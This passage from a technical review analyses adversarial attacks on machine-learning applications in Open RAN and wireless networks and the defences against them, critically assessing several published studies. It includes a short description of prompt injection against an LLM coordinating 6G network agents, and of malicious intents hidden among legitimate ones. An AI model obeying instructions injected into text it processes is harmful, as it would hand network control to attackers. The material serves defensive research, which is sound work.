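An attacker who can edit records directly does not have to find packets that produce them. Open RAN offers such an opportunity because applications from different companies share the same data. It has two controllers:

| | Near-real-time controller | Non-real-time controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | More than 1 second, often minutes or hours |
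| Applications | xApps | rApps |
| Example | Detecting interference and adjusting transmissions | Switching off cells when demand is low |
| Where applications get data | A shared data layer inside the controller | Data services in the operator's management system |

The non-real-time controller also sends policies to the near-real-time controller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that an application cannot spend the whole time limit on its decision, because collecting measurements, sending them and carrying out the action also take up part of that time.

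An xApp reads measurements from the shared data layer and can write results there for other xApps to use. If one xApp records interference in the factory's cell and another is supposed to respond, a malicious third xApp could change the record before the second reads it. To do this, it has to get past several protections. The operator signs a certificate for each application, checks that nobody has altered its code, and sets rules for which data it can read and write.

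*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja et al., 2025) argues that these protections can fail because a signed application may contain dormant malicious code, most controllers do not monitor applications after installation, and an operator may grant write access when read access is enough. These weaknesses are plausible, and the paper's experiments assume that the attacker has already exploited one.

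### Hiding a jammer from an xApp

Gajjar and colleagues first attacked an xApp that classifies spectrograms of the received signal to decide whether a jammer is present. The attacker knows nothing about the xApp's neural network but can read the spectrograms and the resulting decisions. The attacker trains several surrogate models on this data, uses one of them to compute a perturbation, and adds it to the spectrograms in the shared data layer.

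The table shows how many spectrograms the xApp still classified correctly. The parameter $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the universal perturbations changed the images by about 0.15 on average, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the xApp | Universal, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Universal, $\epsilon=0.5$ | Computed for each image, $\epsilon=0.2$ |
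|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the xApp | 98.9% | 90.2% | 35.8% | 5.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 98.8% | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 96.9% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.2% | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 96.3% | 76.4% | 50.3% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the best universal perturbations did real damage, but only when they were large. At $\epsilon=0.1$, no surrogate whose design differed from the xApp's brought accuracy below 96%. A surrogate's agreement with the xApp was also a poor predictor of how well its attack worked. ResNet copied the xApp's decisions almost perfectly, yet at $\epsilon=0.5$ its universal perturbation did less harm than that of the single-layer model, which disagreed with the xApp on more than a third of the images. None of the reported comparisons used random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage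 depends on the perturbations' design.

The attacker uses a universal perturbation, computed in advance, because there is too little time to compute a new one for each spectrogram. Doing so took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, went through unaltered. These figures imply that a new spectrogram arrived about every half second. The delay was probably due more to the computer than to the method, since a graphics processor can compute a gradient through networks of this size in a small fraction of a second. However, an operator may not give a third-party xApp access to such hardware.

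The network test used real radio equipment, with a device sending data to a base station while a jammer transmitted. Without the attack, the xApp detected the interference, and the base station adapted its modulation and error correction to keep the link working. Under the attack, the xApp missed the interference and the base station kept a fixed setting, which raised the block error rate and lowered the data rate. Gajjar and colleagues plot these losses but give no average. The attack needed a real jammer, because the perturbation did harm only by hiding the jamming from the xApp.

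### Switching off cells at peak hours

The second target was an rApp that saves power. Each sector in its network has one coverage cell, which stays on, and two capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp chooses among six actions, such as switching both capacity cells off, based on the load on these cells and their neighbours. Gajjar and colleagues trained and tested it on 40 days of load data, recorded every 15 minutes, from a city's mobile network.

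The attacker here wanted the rApp to take one particular action. With MobileNet as the surrogate and $\epsilon=0.5$, a universal perturbation produced the chosen action in 68.8% of cases and some wrong action in 90.0%. With the rApp's own design as the surrogate, these rates rose to 78.6% and 95.3%. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the MobileNet attack produced the chosen action only 14.6% of the time. Increasing $\epsilon$ did not always make the attack more successful. With DenseNet as the surrogate, the chosen action occurred in 1.7% of cases at $\epsilon=0.1$, none at 0.2, 44.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5.

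Speed matters much less when attacking an rApp. Projected gradient descent (PGD) took nearly 30 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each, so an attacker could process about 250 inputs between two load reports. The attacker would need universal perturbations only for larger networks.

To measure the effect on users, Gajjar and colleagues emulated a network in which the attack had switched off two of six capacity cells at peak time. Users moved to the coverage cell, which could not serve them all as well, and the total download rate dropped suddenly. The paper plots this drop but does not give a number for it. The test assumes that the attack succeeds, though many attempts with a smaller perturbation would fail.

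### What distillation and adversarial training achieved

Gajjar and colleagues report that their attack overcame both defensive distillation and adversarial training. For the interference xApp, distillation forced the attacker to increase the average change to the spectrograms by only 0.05, while adversarial training forced an increase of 0.16, to a total of 0.35. Adversarial training was also the better defence overall for the power-saving rApp, though distillation worked better against small perturbations.

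This seems to contradict Kuzlu and colleagues, who reported that distillation protected models that predict the best beam. Both results could be right, because distillation can make a model's own gradients less useful to an attacker, but Gajjar and colleagues' attacker instead uses the gradients of a surrogate trained on the defended model's decisions. Gajjar and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it separately. The two studies also concern different tasks and inputs, so neither establishes how well distillation would protect a new xApp.

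Their verdict on adversarial training is arguably too harsh. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average change of 0.35 is about a third of the full scale, and any program that checks the data should detect such spectrograms as abnormal. However, the defender trained on perturbations from the attacker's DenseNet surrogate, which a real operator could not know. An attacker with a different surrogate might need a smaller change.

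### How much crafted data adds to write access

Replaying old data is simpler for an attacker who can already write to the network's data. To make the rApp switch off cells at noon, the attacker could replace the noon readings with genuine readings from three in the morning. The rApp would respond correctly to the readings it received. To hide a jammer, the attacker could overwrite new spectrograms with ones recorded before the jamming began. Replay needs no surrogate and should work on a conventional algorithm too.

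Gajjar and colleagues did not compare their attack with replay. Crafting a perturbation would be worth the effort if the attacker could change the data only slightly, for example because the operator checks readings against a second source. But the study's universal perturbations had little effect when small. If load readings run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with $\epsilon=0.5$ could make a cell that is 80% busy appear 30% busy. An attacker who can change readings that much could replace them with low values instead of crafting a perturbation.

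Intruders inside a mobile network may also be able to cause harm without deceiving any model. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University found 84 previously unknown flaws in open-source 4G and 5G core software, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Report 84 Flaws in 4G and 5G Cores* (2026). Someone who can reach the core's internal interfaces could use such flaws to cut off service or take over a user's session. An xApp does not automatically have that access.

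Manipulating data can conceal an attack. A crash or a hijacked session may point to an intruder, but if the power-saving rApp switches off a cell, this looks like a poor decision. Replay offers the same concealment, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the need to protect the data than for a particular danger from small perturbations. Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the shared data and the applications' behaviour, and regularly reviewing write permissions.

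### Dividing capacity between slices

A *network slice* is a share of a mobile network's capacity reserved for one kind of service, such as factory sensors or video. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the preferred way to bring machine learning into Open RAN, because it can adapt to changing traffic. A reinforcement learning controller observes a *state*, such as the amount of data waiting in each slice, chooses an action, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the action worked. Over time, it learns which actions bring the highest rewards.

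An attacker can target the state or the reward. Suppose the controller divides 100 blocks of radio capacity and has tried two splits. Giving the sensors 30 blocks earns an average reward of 0.9, and giving them 10 earns 0.7. If the attacker subtracts 0.5 from a share $q$ of the rewards reported for the first split, its average becomes

$$0.9 - 0.5q,$$

which is below 0.7 once $q$ exceeds 0.4. A controller that compares plain averages will then prefer to starve the sensors. This is poisoning, and a controller that keeps learning in use remains exposed to it.

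Falsifying the state is an evasion attack and works on a controller that has finished learning. The attacker makes the sensors' queue look short, so the controller gives the sensors too little capacity and the real queue grows. If it grows by 20 packets each second, the attacker has to hide 20 packets after one second and 200 after ten. A perturbation that starts small may soon become too large to go unnoticed, a difficulty that attacks on a single classification do not have.

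An attacker without write access could instead change the true state, for instance by making hijacked devices send bursts of traffic when this would most mislead the controller. Gajjar and colleagues tested only classifiers and left reinforcement learning to future work. They cite two earlier studies of attacks on learned resource allocation in Open RAN and one of backdoors in reinforcement-learning xApps. In a live network, a slice's losses would also depend on whether the operator guarantees each slice a minimum allocation that the learned controller cannot reduce.

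### Malicious instructions among network intents

In *intent-based networking*, an operator or customer states a goal, called an *intent*, and software turns it into network settings. For example, the factory might ask for its pump readings to arrive within 20 milliseconds. An intent is often a short structured text.

Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* describes a study of *adversarial intent injection* by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. In this attack, someone with a stolen API key, the credential that lets a program submit requests, hides malicious intents among legitimate ones. One malicious example looks like a routine edit but removes evidence by changing a rule that discards certain traffic so that it keeps limited logs instead of full ones.

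There is no gap here between feature space and problem space, because the attacker writes the text that the software reads. Stealing a key and submitting a harmful request is an adversarial attack only if the attacker words the request to deceive a learned translator or detector. The experiments tested only detection, not whether the injected intents would have changed a network.

The researchers constructed 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 malicious ones and made nine variants of each. Because the timing of requests might reveal attackers, they tested four arrival patterns for the malicious intents, which were a fixed average pace, random, speeding up and slowing down. Their detectors examine runs of up to six consecutive requests and pass suspicious runs to a person.

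| Detector | Malicious cases caught |
|---|---|
| List of 88 suspicious terms | About 10% of intents |
| Earlier detector that judges one request at a time | Roughly 50 to 60% |
| New detector trained on labelled examples | 75 to 96% of runs, depending on the pattern |
| New detector trained only on normal activity | Best in three of the four patterns, but missed about a third of runs at the fixed pace |

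These rates are hard to apply to a real network because the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious to imitate ambiguous cases. If the 20 originals and their variants were all the malicious examples, 250 intents were then labelled malicious, and more than a third of those were harmless. A detector that judged every request correctly by its content would then match only 64% of the malicious labels, close to the earlier detector's rate.

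Judging runs of requests is also easier than judging single requests. If 250 of 1,100 intents are labelled malicious and their order is random, about 79% of runs of six contain at least one malicious intent. A detector that flagged every run would therefore catch every malicious run and usually be right. On a network where one request in 10,000 is malicious, nearly all of that detector's alarms would be false. The published detection rates therefore mean little without the false-alarm rates, which the news report does not give.

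Other checks could catch some injected intents. *NetInspector* (2026) includes a benchmark for conflicts between intents, such as when one intent allows traffic that another forbids, or when two intents use different names for the same service. A conflict check could stop an intent that contradicts a standing rule, but it would miss the reduced logging unless a rule protected the logs. Li and colleagues note that 3GPP's specification for intents includes a feasibility check before the network acts. This check guards mainly against mistakes, since a malicious request can also be feasible.

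An attacker with a valid key might delay urgent intents by flooding the system with harmlessly worded ones. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a system met a 10-second limit for every request sent on its own, but for none when about five requests arrived per second.

Attacks can also come from inside the management system. *Secure AI/ML-based Control in Intent-based Management System* reports that a compromised component can mislead the learned models that carry out intents and degrade the system's performance.

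The danger may grow if large language models interpret the requests. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) describes a future 6G network in which many software agents rely on one large model that takes instructions in ordinary language. An attacker could try *prompt injection*, which hides instructions inside text that looks legitimate, such as the description field of a customer's request. According to the paper, a weakness in the shared model would be a weakness in the entire network. That would be true if every agent acted on the model's output without checking it. If a separate program with fixed rules limited what each customer could change, an injected instruction could do harm only within that customer's permissions.

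## Defences and what each one guarantees

A fixed rule that limits what a customer can change holds regardless of what text an attacker writes. Defences for learned models rarely offer such a firm guarantee. Most only improve a model's average accuracy under attacks someone has already tried. A few come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the output. Others leave the model unchanged and raise an alarm when an input looks suspicious.

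| Promise | Methods | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Better average results under known attacks | Adversarial training, defensive distillation, denoising, randomisation | The attacker uses a method or budget that the designers did not try |
| A proven bound | Randomised smoothing, deep partition aggregation | The attack is larger than the bound |
| An alarm | Detectors | The attacker evades the model and the detector together, or false alarms bury the real ones |

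### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(y,c)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, y+\delta,\, c)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the received samples, $c$ for the correct answer and $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation budget. For each training example, the inner part finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the inner maximum, so a low loss does not guarantee that the model withstands perturbations the search missed.

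Adversarial training with 20 PGD steps per example takes roughly 21 times as many gradient computations as standard training. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one, so even the pump sensor could use it.

How much the defender must know in advance is less clear. Khan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) and *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) all indicate that the training attack should match the real one. But the formula specifies only a budget, not an attack method, so a model trained against a strong search should also resist weaker searches with the same budget. This protection does not extend to a larger budget, a better search, or a different kind of limit, such as one on total energy rather than the largest single change. The defender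 therefore needs to know the attacker's limits more than the attacker's method, and over the air those limits depend on the attacker's location.

A weak search can also make a model seem more secure than it is. Training with single-step attacks can cause "catastrophic overfitting", where the model resists the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) almost perfectly but fails against PGD. Testing with PGD typically reveals the problem. Bui and colleagues warn of catastrophic overfitting, but they wrongly count PGD among the attacks that single-step training stops.

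Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested defended models against attacks stronger than those used in training. They trained five types of neural network to recognise activities or people from Wi-Fi channel measurements, using perturbations 20 dB below the signal. They then attacked the networks with perturbations 10 dB below the signal, which have ten times the energy. The attack changed the stored measurements, not the radio signal. On laboratory recordings, activity recognition averaged 95.2% accuracy without an attack and 36.3% with one. On recordings from real homes and offices, the figures were 84.4% and 9.0%. The comparison didn't include an undefended model under the same attack, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

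Networks that identify people kept more than 98% accuracy under attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is intrinsically easier to defend. But attacks on it were also harder, because they had to make the network name one chosen person, while any error counted as a success against activity recognition. In the laboratory data, identification scored higher under attack (99.9%) than without an attack (95.8%), which suggests that naming any other wrong person was not counted as an error.

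### How distillation hid the problem

*Defensive distillation* changes the last step of a classifier, the *softmax*, which turns the network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities. It divides the scores by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at, say, $T=100$ and uses its probabilities as labels for a second network, also trained at $T=100$. In use, the second network runs at $T=1$. (Bui and colleagues describe the second network as simpler than the first, but in this defence the two are the same size.)

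In early tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed why in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Training at $T=100$ makes the second network's scores about 100 times larger, so when the temperature drops to 1, one probability is almost exactly 1 and the others are almost exactly 0. The gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though nearby inputs that fool the network still exist.

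Carlini and Wagner calculated their gradients from the raw scores instead. Their attacks succeeded on every image, with perturbations about as small as those needed without distillation. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 91% to 0.5%, but it had no effect on the size of perturbation their attacks needed. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by designing images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence and applying them to the distilled network.

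FGSM still failed after the scores were divided by $T$, which should have restored its gradients, and this failure remained unexplained. Anyone who had tested distillation only with FGSM would have concluded that the defence worked.

A defence has to be tested against an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking the defended model directly with a strong method and checking whether high-confidence examples from an undefended model transfer to it. Few of the wireless defences in the literature have passed both tests. A new attack removed part of the apparent benefit of Zhai and colleagues' retrained channel-feedback system, and distillation failed against Gajjar and colleagues' surrogate-based attack on Open RAN applications.

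### Cleaning or randomising the input

A *denoiser* tries to remove the perturbation before classification. As with Khan and colleagues' autoencoder, an attacker who knows the denoiser can design a perturbation that gets through it. Denoising also doesn't alert the operator to an attack, because it processes every input the same way.

In radio, the simplest denoiser is a filter. In Wen and colleagues' tests, filtering weakened ordinary PGD but not a perturbation confined to the signal's own band. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combined a low-pass filter with added random noise, which raised a modulation classifier's accuracy in simulation by an average of about 19% under FGSM and 18% under PGD, though neither attack was adapted to the filter. The filter also works poorly for some signals. It removed almost 10 dB from single-sideband AM signals but only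 3 dB from the perturbation, which made the attack stronger relative to the signal.

*Randomisation* makes a random change each time the model runs, such as adding noise or switching off some neurons, so that the gradient fluctuates. This hinders an attacker who computes one gradient, but an attacker with a copy of the model can run it repeatedly and average the gradients. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the random part to a tenth of its size in a single run. The defender can also average over many runs, which makes randomisation a provable defence.

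### A radius that no perturbation can beat

*Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. The receiver makes many copies of a frame of radio samples, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and classifies them all. The most common label is the answer. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that get this label, or in practice a cautious lower estimate of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's length $\|\delta\|$ stays below the *certified radius*

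$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for $p=0.5$, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. The noisy copies form a cloud around the frame, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, that boundary is $1.28\sigma$ from the centre, so any shorter shift leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side. This holds however the attacker found the perturbation.

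Take a frame of 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers, scaled so that its total energy is 1. Suppose the receiver adds noise 10 dB below the signal and 90% of the copies agree. The noise energy is 0.1 in total, so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.1/256} \approx 0.0198, \qquad R = 0.0198 \times 1.28 \approx 0.025.$$

A perturbation of that length has energy $R^2 \approx 0.00064$, which is 32 dB below the signal, and the guarantee covers nothing stronger. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, at 10 dB below the signal, halved the accuracy of a classifier with inputs of this size. That perturbation had about 150 times the energy that the certificate allows.

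The radius is so small for the same reason that crafted interference is more effective than jamming in the linear example. The added noise has a typical length of $16\sigma$, but it is spread over 256 directions, while the attacker can put the whole perturbation into one.

Better agreement among the noisy copies increases the radius only a little. Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 copies and require 99.9% confidence. If all 10,000 agree, the receiver can safely assume a $p$ of no more than 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$ and covers perturbations up to 24 dB below the signal. More noise would increase $\sigma$ but make the frame harder to classify. How much smoothing adds to the noise already in a radio signal depends on the link. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as slight, but in this example a frame that arrived with a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB would drop to about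 9 dB.

If the noise-to-signal ratio and $p$ stay the same, doubling the number of values in each input lowers the certified perturbation level by 3 dB. This helps explain why Gopalakrishnan and Hailes could certify 82.1% of laboratory activity recordings although accuracy under attack was only 28.6%. Their average certified radius was 0.59, and each recording has 85,500 values. If those values have a typical size of 1, as the described scaling implies, a certificate of average radius covers only perturbations at least about 54 dB below the signal. The attack was much stronger, at 10 dB below the signal, so both percentages can be correct.

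### When the attacker's power limit is at the transmitter

The theorem concerns the perturbation at the classifier's input. A real attacker's limit applies at the transmitter, and the channel $g$ lies in between. For a sensor that transmits $x$ over the channel $h$, the guarantee holds only if

$$|g|^2 P \le R^2\,|h|^2\,\|x\|^2,$$

where $P$ is the attacker's energy. The operator knows $R$ and can estimate $h$, but usually knows neither $P$ nor $g$.

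Suppose the pump sensor transmits at 10 milliwatts and the attacker is equally far from the base station. The certificate in the example then covers attackers that transmit at up to about 6 microwatts, far less than any ordinary radio. It covers a 100-milliwatt attacker only if the attacker's signal loses at least 42 dB more than the sensor's on the way to the base station. If received power falls with the cube of distance, the attacker must be at least 25 times as far away as the sensor, or a kilometre away if the sensor is at 40 metres. An attacker who aims a beam with 32 antennas gains another 15 dB, which increases the required distance to more than 3 kilometres.

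Certification of a wireless classifier does not guarantee that it will withstand an attacker using a given piece of equipment. To claim that, an operator would also have to assume a limit on how close an attacker can get, and a fence may do more to enforce that limit than a better model.

### Bounds for flow records and training data

Smoothing also works on the records that intrusion detectors use, but distances mean something different there. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares its certificates with an attack computed on a surrogate model. In every case, the detector resisted the attack better than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attack limited the change to each feature separately, while the certificate limits the Euclidean length of the combined change. If each of 75 features may change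 by $\varepsilon$, that length can reach $8.7\varepsilon$. The paper therefore treats the comparison as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificate covers the whole attack. Length is also a poor measure of what malware can do, since a flow that takes twice as long may lie far outside the certified radius and still deliver the same packets.

A guarantee against poisoning requires a bound on changes to the training data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) treats training and prediction as one calculation and randomises the inputs to both. This makes it possible to prove robustness to backdoor attacks, but each new random version of the training set requires training another model.

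*Deep partition aggregation* needs a fixed number of models. It works in three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any data into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each partition.
3. In use, all $k$ models vote.

An example that an attacker adds lands in one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $m$ added examples cannot change the result as long as

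$$2m < n_1 - n_2.$$

If all 15 models agree, the guarantee covers 7 added examples. It covers only 3 altered examples, because altering an example may make the hash move it to another partition, which can affect two models.

### The energy cost of partitioning

In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (August 2026), Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues measured how much energy this defence uses. The intended application was Open RAN controllers, but they tested an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and ran it on desktop computers. The attacker poisoned 5% to 40% of the data.

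With 15 partitions, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The attacker's intended errors affected under 1% of the relevant pictures until the poisoned share passed 15%, then rose to 28% at a share of 40%. This is far more protection than the proof guarantees. Five per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures is 2,500, but with 15 partitions the proof covers at most 7 poisoned pictures. With 500 partitions the limit is still no more than 249, and accuracy was only about 50%. The results are evidence that voting helped against this attack, which is weaker than the proof suggested by the method's name.

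The run with 500 partitions used over 200 watt-hours more than the run with 15. Losada and colleagues put the increase at more than 10%, which implies that the smaller run used up to about 2 kilowatt-hours. The share of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use. Losada and colleagues did not report the energy use of an undefended model, so how much energy the defence adds is unknown.

The extra energy used in training may be modest, because each picture still goes to only one model. A base station that draws a kilowatt consumes 200 watt-hours in 12 minutes, so an operator would hardly notice the extra training energy if retraining were rare. Voting, however, requires running 15 models instead of one for every decision. Losada and colleagues also warn that a defence with a recognisable pattern of power use could reveal to an attacker which defence is running.

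### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million frames:

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

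Whether a 1% false-alarm rate matters depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A base station that classified 1,000 frames per second would produce 864,000 false alarms a day, too many to investigate. If an alarm only makes the receiver use its conventional algorithm for one frame, that rate does little harm, unless an attacker triggers alarms on purpose.

If the detector's errors are independent, requiring 5 flags in 10 consecutive frames would cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 group in 40 million and would almost certainly catch an attack that lasted for all 10 frames. But a pump with an unusual vibration can cause false alarms frame after frame, and an attacker who perturbs one frame at a time would never reach five flags.

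### A detector that measures power consumption

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects perturbed inputs by measuring the power a microcontroller uses while it runs a small neural network, whereas detectors usually examine the model's inputs or internal values. Perturbed inputs activate neurons in unusual combinations, which slightly changes the chip's power consumption. For each class, the method stores a reference trace from one normal input and records how closely about 100 other normal traces match it. It flags a new input if its trace matches the reference much less closely than those traces did. The defender doesn't need access to the model's parameters or examples of attacks.

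Paul and Zuzak tested the detector on two chips of a type common in IoT devices, using networks that recognise digits, photographs and spoken commands. Over 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The published rates imply roughly 68,000 normal inputs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 20,000. If that held in service, at least two thirds of the alarms would be real even if only one input in 10,000 were an attack.

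The detector's results may not hold in service, because temperature and ageing also change power consumption, and the operator has to record new reference traces when they do. None of the tests used radio signals. The adaptive attack was also weak. The attacker knew the alarm threshold but only reduced the perturbation's strength until the alarm stopped, and by then the network classified the input correctly. A stronger attacker would search for a perturbation that causes the error while keeping the neurons' activity close to that of a genuine member of the wrong class.

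Checking an input on the chip itself added about 1.6 milliseconds to a network that ran in just under 1 millisecond. That running time cannot apply to all three networks tested, because the largest needs about 40 million multiplications per picture, which would take such a chip hundreds of milliseconds. The method also relies on a 26.25 MHz signal, which the chips' built-in converters cannot record directly because they take only about 5 million samples a second. An external converter took 105 million, so the accuracy figures may not apply to the cheaper version that needs no extra hardware.

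### Device, edge or network

Certificates require far more computation than this detector. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed standard smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies of each small photograph.

| Defence | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power-based detection (Paul and Zuzak) | Microcontroller | About 1.6 ms per input |
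| Smoothing certificate (Lin and colleagues) | Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer | 240 to 691 s per input |
| Smoothing certificate (Lin and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor | 33 to 92 s per input |
| Smoothing certificate (Lin and colleagues) | Data-centre graphics processor | 9.8 s per input |
| 500 partitions instead of 15 (Losada and colleagues) | Desktop computer | Over 200 Wh more in total |

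If a Raspberry Pi draws 5 watts, computing the slowest of these certificates uses almost 1 watt-hour, about a third of the energy in an AA battery. The pump sensor is a much smaller device and could not store most of the networks.

Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut that runs the network once and estimates mathematically how noise would affect the output, which takes 0.9 to 2.8 seconds on the two small computers. They report certifying 85.4% of photographs with a network that was never trained on noise. Standard smoothing, which actually adds the noise, certified only 8.4% with such a network. It is a warning sign that the shortcut certifies so many more, because it treats the network as almost linear near each input, and noise of this strength may go well beyond the range where that holds. Its certificates depend on this approximation, so they are weaker guarantees than the ones proved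 for standard smoothing.

A receiver does not need a certificate for every decision. In use, it could take a vote over 100 noisy copies of each input, while the operator runs the 100,000-copy calculation in the laboratory to learn the typical certified radius. The vote would still hinder attackers, but no individual decision would come with a proof. Even 100 runs may take too long. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that their simplest network takes 1.12 milliseconds per input on a small device and another takes 446 milliseconds, so 100 runs would take about 0.1 seconds with the first and 45 seconds with the second. The faster network needs over three times as much memory, so a cheap device might have room only for the slower one.

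The best place for a defence also depends on where the attack enters. A defence in the cloud cannot repair a channel estimate that the base station used milliseconds earlier. These places suit different tasks:

- **On the device**, the sensor can run a model that underwent adversarial training elsewhere, at no extra cost per reading. It can also protect the stored model from copying. *TinyML Security* (2024) lists memory read and write protection as practical because common microcontrollers already include it, while constant encryption of the memory is probably too demanding.
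- **At the edge**, a base station or gateway has mains power and access to the radio samples. Filters, small votes and detectors for radio attacks belong here, provided that they meet the deadline.
- **In the network**, servers have time for partitioned training and can compare alarms from many sites. They are also the natural place to filter updates in federated learning.

Sending suspicious cases from the edge to a larger model adds delay and creates a new target. *Think Fast* (2025) describes a gateway that detects intrusions locally within milliseconds and sends the results to a remote language model for interpretation. The remote step accounts for most of the delay. An attacker could trigger it repeatedly to drain a battery-powered gateway, although a sudden rise in energy use would be a sign of the attack.

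### Conventional measures

Several older security measures require no knowledge of the model, and they often remove an opportunity for attack that a learned defence can only make less useful to the attacker.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Forged readings from outsiders | Perturbed radio samples, false readings from a hijacked sensor |
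| Access control | Unauthorised changes to stored data | Anything an authorised application may write |
| Randomised pilots | Waveforms designed to match a known pilot | The interference's power |
| Frequency hopping | Most interference from an attacker who cannot follow the hops | An attacker who can predict or quickly detect them |
| Multiple antennas | Much of the interference from other directions | An attacker in the sensor's direction |

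*Authentication* with a secret key protects the pump's reading on its way to the AI service, but it cannot protect a classifier or channel estimator that processes the radio wave before there is a message to check. *Access control* does not reduce accuracy, and it can deny an application the write access that Gajjar and colleagues' attack needed.

Randomised pilots disrupt the term $gd/p$ that the attacker adds to the channel estimate for a pilot $p$. If the sign of each pilot follows a secret random sequence, the sign of this term also flips at random, and the perturbation acts like noise of the same power. In Zhai and colleagues' simulation of channel feedback, noise aimed at the device caused an error of 36%, compared with 121% for the designed signal. Randomisation might achieve a reduction of about that size, but it cannot do better on its own. Every device that uses the pilots also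 has to know the sequence, so one hijacked device could reveal it.

With *frequency hopping*, the sensor and the base station change channels in a secret pattern. If the pattern uses 50 channels, an attacker who covers them all can put only a fiftieth of the power into each, a loss of 17 dB. An attacker who stays on one channel hits one transmission in 50. Hopping weakens jamming and crafted interference equally, but it takes up spectrum that other devices could use.

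Multiple antennas help in a similar way. A base station that combines the signals from 32 antennas to favour the sensor weakens interference from an unrelated direction by 15 dB on average, relative to the sensor's signal. This requires an accurate channel estimate, so the pilots need protection first. The sensor has only one antenna, so it gains nothing on the downlink.

These measures can also weaken an attack enough for a certificate to cover it. Suppose interference would arrive 10 dB below the sensor's signal at each antenna. Hopping and combining together would reduce it to 42 dB below, and the certificate in the smoothing example covers attacks at least 32 dB below. However, the 15 dB reduction from combining is an average over directions, and it would almost disappear for an attacker standing behind the pump, as seen from the base station. That attack would arrive about 27 dB below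 the signal, which is too strong for the certificate to cover.

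## What the attacks mean for AI services that rely on the network

A misaimed beam or a wrongly labelled signal matters to the factory only if it changes the AI service's diagnosis of the pump or delays that diagnosis until the bearing has failed.

### A correct answer before the deadline

The *reliability* of an AI service is the probability that a request gets a correct answer before its deadline. With $T$ as the time taken and $D$ as the deadline,

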